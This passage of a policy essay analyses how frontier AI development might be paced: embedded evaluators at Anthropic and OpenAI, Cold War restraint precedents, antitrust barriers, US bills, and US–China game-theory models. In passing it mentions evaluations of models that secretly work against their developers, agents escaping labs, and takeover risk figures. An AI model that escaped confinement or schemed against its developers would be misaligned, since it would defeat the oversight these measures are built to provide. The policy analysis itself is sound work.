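Rivals can respond only to restraint they can observe. In his September essay, Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with employee-like access, as the main way to make pacing verifiable. They are meant to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Banking supervisors similarly work inside some large banks. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without asking its rivals to go first.

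Sam Altman matched the commitment for OpenAI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only that "Dario is right" and promised nothing specific. The White House Accord of late September then committed six companies to independent evaluation, but not to employee-level access.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company, as its evaluator. The choice was awkward because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

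The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without the company's approval, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. As described, none of these categories would stop METR from publishing the date a training run began, which a rival would need to know to believe in a pause.

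OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, though the two may agree on a broader test of monitoring |
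| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and it can't publish results about unreleased models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, can talk only to some of its staff, and don't check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the arrangement a retreat. OpenAI presents the work as a first phase and connects it to the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

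METR now works in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could be the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe, telling each company whether the other has kept a conditional pledge. It probably sees enough to do this at Anthropic, but at OpenAI it can look closely at one training run, and a company that wanted to break a pause would start a different one. For this to work, OpenAI would have to widen METR's access, and both companies' contracts with METR would have to let it share its findings with the other company.

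### Two precedents from the end of the Cold War

States have also used conditional restraint, with very different results. On 6 August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States stopped too. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and to develop new ones, and that it could not adequately verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out about twenty tests. In December 1986 his government warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

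The Soviet pledge to stop nuclear testing had nearly everything that Anthropic's pledge lacks: a named rival, a clear definition of compliance, dates, and a stated response. In 1986 the Soviet Union even let American scientists install earthquake sensors near its main test site. The pledge failed because the American government preferred to keep testing even while the Soviet Union did not, and better drafting could not have changed that preference.

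On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to respond, but did not make the withdrawal depend on it. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and both countries withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections.

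Both sides wanted to get rid of the weapons they were giving up. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so many American short-range weapons in Europe had lost their targets. After the attempted coup in Moscow that August, both governments also feared that somebody might steal Soviet warheads. Bush's withdrawal made sense even if Gorbachev did nothing, and Gorbachev could match it without weakening his country much. In the payoff example's terms, the two sides were close to the zone in which restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its part, but without inspections nobody could check.

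Nuclear testing became easier to stop once interests had changed. Gorbachev's reply in October 1991 included a new one-year halt to Soviet tests, and a year later the US Congress halted American tests.

A pause in training the next model looks more like the test moratorium of 1985, because a rival that believes the next model will win it customers or military strength would rather continue. Restraint is most likely to spread, as it did in 1991, when it concerns practices that companies already regret. All of them risk embarrassment if agents in training can reach the open internet, so one company could publicly end that access, invite the others to follow, and lose little if they don't.

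### How these pledges fail

A pledge can depend on so many rivals that it never takes effect, so a company that requires every frontier developer in every country to join has promised almost nothing. If each rival has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is 64% with two rivals, 33% with five and 7% with twelve.

Requiring fewer rivals to join is better if those who join can tolerate the few who don't. A company can also restrain itself more as more competitors join, for example by pausing for two weeks alone and adding two weeks for each competitor that joins. Each competitor's decision then affects the length of the pause, and no single competitor can block it by refusing.

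Clauses like OpenAI's let a company lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, without committing it to raise them when a rival is more careful. A company that wants to match its rivals could also promise to match their improvements, and set a minimum level of safeguards that it will keep whatever anyone else does.

Breaches can also come to light too late for the response to matter. The only precedent Anthropic names in its June report is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles. According to the American government, Russia was testing a banned missile by about 2008. The United States made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

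An AI company's lead over its rivals is months at most. If a company with a three-month lead stops completely and relies on the invented company's terms, with fortnightly reports and seven days for an explanation, a rival that cheats could gain about three weeks, or a quarter of that lead. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI lasts four months, so a pledge that relied on a report at the end of it could leave the honest company in second place before anyone noticed the cheating. OpenAI took 22 days to disclose that it had resumed training, which would also have used up about a quarter of the lead.

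But faster responses make it more likely that rivals will act on a false alarm. Suppose each month there is a 5% chance that a permitted job in a computing cluster looks like a forbidden training run. If the others restart at the first suspicion, the chance that the pause breaks down within a year is 46%, even if nobody cheats. Allowing seven days for an explanation is therefore worth the delay, provided that somebody other than the competitors judges the explanation.

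## Slowing every company in one country

A government can make every company within its borders slow down, while a company that makes a conditional pledge can't force its competitors to join. If Congress made every American frontier developer slow down, none of them would lose customers or staff to an American competitor that carried on. The law would still be unilateral restraint with respect to China, because Congress has no power over companies there.

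Suppose three of the five developers in the earlier example are American and two are Chinese. If one American company shows restraint, the total risk falls from 41.0% to 35.0%. If a law makes all three do so, it falls to 21.4%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the two Chinese developers, whose combined risk is 19%.

A law can also restrain companies when promises fail. In the prisoner's dilemma with a prize of 100, a penalty above 23.2 made restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. If a company expected to be caught only half the time, the penalty would have to be above 46.4, so inspections that double the chance of being caught deter as much as doubling the fine.

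### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

A company can delay a model on its own without breaking competition law. Competitors that agree to delay their models may break it even if their motives are good, because an agreement's legality depends on its effect on the market, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI chiede al Congresso USA se rallentare l’IA è legale* explains. The US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in 1978, when it ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding on price and argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

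Even a conditional pledge carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it. But competitors may legally lobby together for a law that slows all of them.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Two days later, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would be legal. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

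Those two positions are compatible if the talks were about safety and not speed, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October the request had grown, with AI companies asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

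In the first lawsuit, on 18 September, four paying subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI) of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but don't mind if each slows down by itself.

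Their evidence is mostly a set of friendly public replies to Amodei's essay on the day he published it, plus the July statement by AI employees about competitive pressure. The evidence looks thin because nobody named a date or a speed. But American competition law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month each lost 5% of the value for six months, the total loss would be $300 million and the award $900 million. A company's lawyers would take that risk seriously even if they expected to win.

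FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a much smaller exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Under it, a company could warn the others about an escaped agent but could not agree with them on a date to stop training.

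A full waiver would remove the legal obstacle to an agreement, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would still have an incentive to break the agreement. A law that sets the pace itself deals with both problems, because the companies don't need an agreement and face a penalty for going faster.

### The routes on offer

The weakest route already exists. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers:

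- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into outside systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. There is no common auditor or agreed testing method, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards.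 That may help, but a presidential accord doesn't protect them from another lawsuit by subscribers.

Amodei wants a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details of the five principles in his November essay, which would apply only to frontier developers:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
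2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model may not help develop the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators stop companies from training or deploying models above set levels of capability until safety has improved to match. Amodei gives no values for the levels and leaves them to an agency.

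He prefers the fifth principle to a cap on computing power and wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Zvi agrees about the states but doubts that risk reports will constrain a company that treats them as paperwork. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another "for real".

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's essay. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would concern whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and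 it asked other developers to say the same, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Their proposal relies on standards that the laboratories agree among themselves. Without a law behind them, such standards are an agreement between competitors to limit their products, which is what the subscribers are suing over. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman does call the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

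OpenAI would set the limits mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct first word a probability of 1/2 and the correct second word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without bringing it any closer to the limit.

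The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week after the employees' letter in July, has four options:

- A temporary pause, in which companies must spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares, for example 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, with the results and nearly all the code made public. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors.
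- A rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier can help with AI research.
- A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors estimate for each company.

The group considers the risk limit the best option if governments can run it well. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of AI taking over, which regulation might reduce to about 40%. The group translates that into an average risk of about 1% a month with three companies. If each company runs a 1% risk every month, the total after 18 months is about 42%. But the rule is meant to lengthen the takeoff, and over 30 months the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, a regulator would have to lower the monthly limit as the takeoff lengthens, to just under 0.6% for a 30-month takeoff.

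The US government has used one existing power, export controls, which interrupted access to Mythos 5 in 2026. These controls restrict who can use a finished model, but they don't stop an American company from training the next one at home. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that no American authority has the legal power to halt frontier AI. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a slowdown today with little preparation, but accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress.

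| Route | Pause | Confinement | Non-agentic design |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None | Companies promise to keep models from breaking into outside systems | No effect |
| Amodei's five principles | Regulators can block a training run | Binding tests, and a 60 to 90 day wait before a model helps build its successor | A system that advises AI researchers would probably have to wait too |
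| Altman and Brockman's limits | Each limit works as a pause until safeguards are adequate, but nobody enforces it | Standards against misuse | A good predictor could reach a perplexity limit as soon as an agent does |
| Export controls | None | The government can cut off users | No effect |
| AI Futures Project's options | Compulsory, as a stopgap | Only older models can help with AI research | A risk limit would reward it |

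The last column matters for Scientist AI, which is designed to predict well and so should have low perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could stop it at the same point as a far more dangerous agent. Under a limit on risk, a company with a safer but less efficient design could go further than its competitors before reaching the limit. This would give commercial laboratories a reason they don't have now to try non-agentic systems.

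### Whether it hands the lead to China

Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and he has rejected a slowdown because he doesn't want to lose the American lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that China was only "nanoseconds behind" and that America had to win by racing ahead and attracting the world's software developers. American laboratories and policymakers also fear losing the lead, according to Axios, because freely downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap and putting advanced abilities beyond any government's control. A slowdown could also threaten American wealth, about a third of which is in shares that depend on AI's success.

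The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and research. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

By the earlier lead calculation, a year implies that following accounts for about two thirds of Chinese progress if the lead is four months, half if it is six, and a third if it is eight. ChinaTalk similarly estimates that the gap would roughly double if Chinese companies couldn't follow. Both figures are estimates, not measurements.

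The year may be too generous because, as with a single company's pause, followers could keep learning from the leader's existing models until they had nearly caught up. The Chinese companies might therefore draw close in six months, then slow down before overtaking. That would be worse for someone who fears misuse than for someone who fears that China will win outright.

The group also argues that racing doesn't protect a lead that somebody can steal. Suppose American companies at full speed would build a dangerously capable system in 12 months, and Chinese spies would copy its weights a month later. The lead would be one month. If the Americans instead took 18 months and used some of that time to prevent the theft, and Chinese developers needed 24 months on their own, the lead would be six months. These numbers are invented, and the argument fails if the security work fails. The point is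 still serious, since the risk of theft was one of Anthropic's reasons for delaying its own training.

If Chinese dominance looked imminent, the American government could let its companies speed up again. This is a good safeguard if the government can see the danger coming, but a weaker one if Chinese laboratories keep their best systems internal or if American companies need months to restart large training runs.

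mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar case from a more nationalist starting point. People who worry about China often say that it will overtake the United States, and also that its models are copies of American ones. Both can't be entirely true. If Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States can slow the whole world without a treaty. The author admits that the evidence for the dependence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and adds that Chinese researchers also invented several techniques that American laboratories now use.

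The two proposals differ in what they would slow. Under the *America First* proposal, American companies could delay public releases while continuing to improve their models in house, which would keep their lead. The delay would give Chinese companies less to copy and limit misuse, but it would do nothing about agents that escape from American laboratories, where the incidents of 2026 began. The AI Futures Project's proposal would also slow the improvement of internal models, which would give up part of the lead.

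A seemingly short waiting period also uses up the lead. In the earlier calculation, a 90-day wait set a company back 45 days if each new model doubled the speed of research. Under a law, all American companies would lose the same 45 days, so none would fall behind another. But over the six generations Häggström imagines, they would lose 270 days, or about nine months, against a Chinese rival that didn't wait, which is more than the average gap of seven months. If half of the rival's progress came from following them, they would lose four and a half months.

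Huang's objection about software developers is different, and some forms of pacing would address it. A company that must use 70% of its computing power to serve customers will probably sell more AI abroad than it does now, at lower prices. Its next model will come later, but most customers care first about whether the current one is good and cheap.

Most of this dispute comes down to quantities that somebody could measure:

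- How much of Chinese progress depends on American models. *America First* asks for this figure for every major release outside the United States. Withheld models offer one way to estimate it. Suppose Chinese models gain six points a quarter on skills that they can copy from American products, and three points on a skill that American companies have kept off the market. The spillover share for that skill is about one half. One withheld model proves little, but several would give a usable estimate.
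- How large the lead is, counting unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could supply the American half of that figure. The Chinese half is harder to get.
- How easily a foreign government could steal the weights. Professional attackers hired to try would give a better answer than the companies' own assurances.
- How quickly American companies could return to full speed. A short trial of the rules would show this.

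If the American lead were four months and Chinese progress on the withheld skills barely slowed, China would catch up about four months into a full American halt, and Trump's worry would be reasonable. If Chinese progress slowed by two thirds, the same lead would last a year. The estimate of how well American companies secure their weights could change the answer by itself, because companies that can't keep their weights safe don't have much of a lead to protect.

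### Whether the rules protect the leading companies

Ferguson compared the companies' request for an exemption to "moat digging", meaning an attempt to put up barriers against new competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have raised the same worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues against Amodei's plan in remarks that Freedom Bunker reprints. He says that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will write the rules and then shut out competitors. He also complains that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never mentions controlling the officials who could switch it off.

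Amodei replies that the law would bind only frontier developers, not smaller companies. That is a good answer for Argil but a weaker one for a company trying to become the fourth American frontier developer. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% for one with $500 million. The newcomer would start paying that cost in the year it first threatened the leaders.

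Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on the kind of rule. A limit on capability hurts them most, because they have to stop at the limit while everyone else catches up, much as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Leaders who wanted to protect their position would be unlikely to choose it. A licence that takes years to get, or an exemption that lets today's leaders decide together how fast to go, would protect them well. So the FTC has a better case against a broad exemption than critics have against the fifth of Amodei's principles. A public fund for testing newcomers' models would remove much of the leaders' remaining advantage.

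Le Pogam's point about officials is valid for any rule that depends on judgement, because a government that disliked a company could find its risk too high. The AI Futures Project concedes that its preferred option has this weakness, and says minimum shares of computing power are harder to abuse because they apply equally to all frontier companies and an auditor can count them.

### How a company could slip past a national rule

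A company could move the restricted work abroad by training its next model in a foreign data centre or paying a foreign contractor to generate training data. The law can cover some of this if it applies to the company wherever it operates. The AI Futures Project would also forbid companies to buy any AI-generated data from outside. Regulators should be suspicious if a company's overseas computing capacity grows quickly while its reported training at home stays flat. They should also look for stockpiles of training data, since a company can spend a pause preparing data and then train unusually fast when it ends.

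A threshold can also miss a major developer. The voluntary Accord does not include Microsoft, and a law could leave out a company by defining a frontier model too narrowly. A company might stay just under a limit on perplexity while reinforcement learning made its model as dangerous as those above it. The regulator could catch this by testing the best model of every large developer on dangerous tasks, including developers that claim to be below the limit. If one of their models scores as well as those of the regulated companies, the threshold is wrong.

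Rules that cover only products miss what companies do with models in house. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web (2026) explains that it may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI says the model involved was internal and never on the market. When members of the US Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions, it answered some and withheld the logs. Amodei's principles cover internal use, which is their biggest improvement on rules about releases. Their exemption for safety work could still grow, as could the one in Anthropic's own 14-day wait. A law should make companies record what they use the exemption for.

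The waiting period leaves another gap if a company starts selling a new model before the 60 or 90 days have passed. Customers could then use the model for AI research while the company itself could not, and some of those customers might work for Chinese developers. To close the gap, a law would have to stop other developers, at home and abroad, from using the model for AI research, which is difficult when an overseas customer can hide its identity by buying through a reseller.

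### The state of legislation in December 2026

At the beginning of December Congress had passed none of the main proposals. The Banks–Schiff exemption seemed closest, because its sponsors had reportedly folded it into the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. Other proposals were further away:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, had drafted a national framework for AI.
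- In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. OpenAI said it would support either this or the Obernolte–Trahan framework.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after a serious incident. It was still in committee in September.
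- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Casar promoted their bill on the night of Amodei's essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which also quotes critics who think Amodei's plan is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control it, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. That improves the chances of the stricter bills, but Trump, who has said companies should police themselves, can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. He could still sign a bill that both parties and the companies support, most likely the Senate negotiators' bill. From what its sponsors have disclosed, that bill would require safeguards and testing but not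 a slowdown.

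## Agreement between the United States and China

No higher authority can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so it will last only while each government prefers keeping it to breaking it. That depends on what each thinks it could win, how much it fears a disaster, and how far apart the two countries are.

### When a state would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that Edward Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026, works out the conditions. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each decides once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. The rest depends on four quantities:

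- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero at parity.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 a state that loses safely gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. Both states suffer it, whoever causes it.
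- Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is small, a small lead nearly decides the race.

A state that pauses takes full precautions, so it causes no catastrophe if it wins. One that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe in return for speed. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more.

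If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by *e*^*B*, where *B* is 0.15/σ. In the paper's first case, where σ is 0.1 and *W* is 1, racing alone multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

In that case, suppose two states are level and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good (*C* = 2). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.50 to each. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55, so racing alone is worth 0.45.

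| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

This is an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust".

Other values of *C* and Δ give other games. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state will join a pause if *C* is above (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))*q* − 1. It will pause even against a racing rival if *C* is above (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)*q* − 1. With *W* and σ as before, the formulas give these outcomes:

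| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Δ = 0) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% (Δ = 0.1) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% (Δ = 0.2) | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The laggard is usually harder to persuade, because it will probably lose a careful race and so has more to gain by cheating. The leader has less to gain by taking risks, and with a long lead it will slow down even if the laggard doesn't.

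A smaller prize (*W*) and more uncertainty (σ) both help by lowering the two thresholds. At parity, cutting *W* to 0.7 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that isn't sure a sprint would succeed has less reason to try one.

A government's estimate of the risk matters even more. If it thinks racing carries only a 1% chance of catastrophe but brings the same gain in speed, it will match a pause at parity only if *C* is above about 38. Trump, who has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, is presumably nearer to 1% than to 15%. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), which puts *W* close to 1. (SI, for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) Given those two beliefs, racing is the rational choice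 in the model.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control has been rising. They cite the open letter of 2023, Britain's AI safety summit that year and the network of national safety institutes that followed. Most of this happened before Trump returned to office, so it is weak evidence about what his government will do.

In the model, one state still wins when both pause, so its "moratorium" is really a careful race. Suppose instead that both stopped building, and that each valued the present balance of power at 0.5, an invented figure. A state that kept building in secret would be sure to win and would get 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is more than 0.5 only if *C* is below 2.3, however large the gap. So a laggard that needs *C* above 3.6 to accept a careful race should accept a real stop once *C* is above 2.3. The leader would prefer the careful race, which gives it 0.88,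 to the stop, which gives it 0.5. If the model is roughly right, both governments could want restraint but prefer different treaties.

### Whether a narrow lead helps

The Chinese company DeepSeek matched some leading American models in early 2025. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) presents this as a reason for the two countries to cooperate, though many Americans concluded that theirs had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run. But two runners who start at the beginning should agree to cancel the race if they can, because each has an even chance of being killed.

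The winner of a footrace gets the same prize whatever the margin, but in AI each extra step ahead may be worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib accept this objection and say it gives a country that is already winning reason to push harder. However, an extra step is worth least when two countries are level, and each can then cancel the other's effort by matching it.

Roussel and colleagues take the opposite view, that racing is the dominant outcome at parity because neck-and-neck states are most tempted to cut corners. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader cuts back on safety when it sees a rival close behind.

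The formulas partly support both sides. At parity, a deal is easier to keep, because a joint pause can hold once *C* reaches 1.6, lower than at either of the larger gaps. But having no deal is also more dangerous at parity, because mutual racing can persist until *C* reaches 8.9, far higher than with a clear leader.

A modest lead is worse than either at *C* = 2. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning, the laggard expects 0.27 from a joint pause and 0.34 from racing alone, so it races. The leader then races too, and the laggard ends up with −0.07, less than it would have got from the pause. The model's gap isn't measured in months, so nobody knows what chance of winning the present American lead of about seven months corresponds to.

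Goldstein and Salib also assume that the runners can cancel the race and see that the other has stopped. In an AI race, each side would worry that the other had not stopped.

### What a deal would cover, and how cheating would break it

The two governments could agree to pause large training runs, adopt common rules for confining their systems, or limit what AI agents do. How fast each kind of deal collapses depends on how much a government gains each month by cheating and how many months the other takes to notice.

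If one country secretly breaks a joint pause, it gains a month on the other for every month it goes undetected. The gain is smaller under a rule that new models must wait 90 days before helping with AI research. If a new model would double research speed, the country that follows the rule works at half the speed of the one that cheats during the wait. If both countries agree not to use AI in AI research, METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that the compliant country slows to about 60% of its normal speed, so the other gains about 0.4 months for each month it cheats.

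| Agreement | Gained per month | If the other side notices after 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pause in training | 1 month | 4 months | 12 months |
| 90-day wait before new models help with research | up to 0.5 | up to 2 | up to 6 |
| No AI in AI research | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Secure test environments for agents | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

A joint pause would therefore collapse fastest. Four months of hidden training would use up more than half of a seven-month lead, and the honest side would have to restart as soon as it found out. China would gain less than the table shows if, as many Americans think, its companies depend on copying American models.

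A large training run is also the hardest breach to hide. Goldstein and Salib argue that building the very best systems will take conspicuous industrial capacity, and that the two countries need to check only those systems, not every model. Using AI for research is harder to detect because from outside it looks like any other work in a data centre. If the other side spotted a secret training run after four months but took a year to notice secret research, the training run would gain the cheating country 4 months and the research 4.8. A research ban could therefore last longer than a ban on large training runs and still do more harm before it failed.

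Rules for secure testing would hold up well, because a country that lets its own AI agents escape during tests is the first to be harmed and gains little useful speed.

Limits on military agents are the one kind the two presidents have discussed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough, or whether a commander must confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

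Monitoring would be very hard, since the same drone can be programmed to wait for approval or to act without it. But in peacetime neither side gains much by cheating, and both want to control their own weapons. The pressure to cheat would come in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The understanding would matter most in the first days of a war, but it will probably hold only until then.

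### Three ways to enforce restraint

The United States could use its control over advanced chips to make China agree to limits and keep them. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, lag only because they lack computing power, and stay close by exploiting loopholes in export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to close a loophole that let them rent American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

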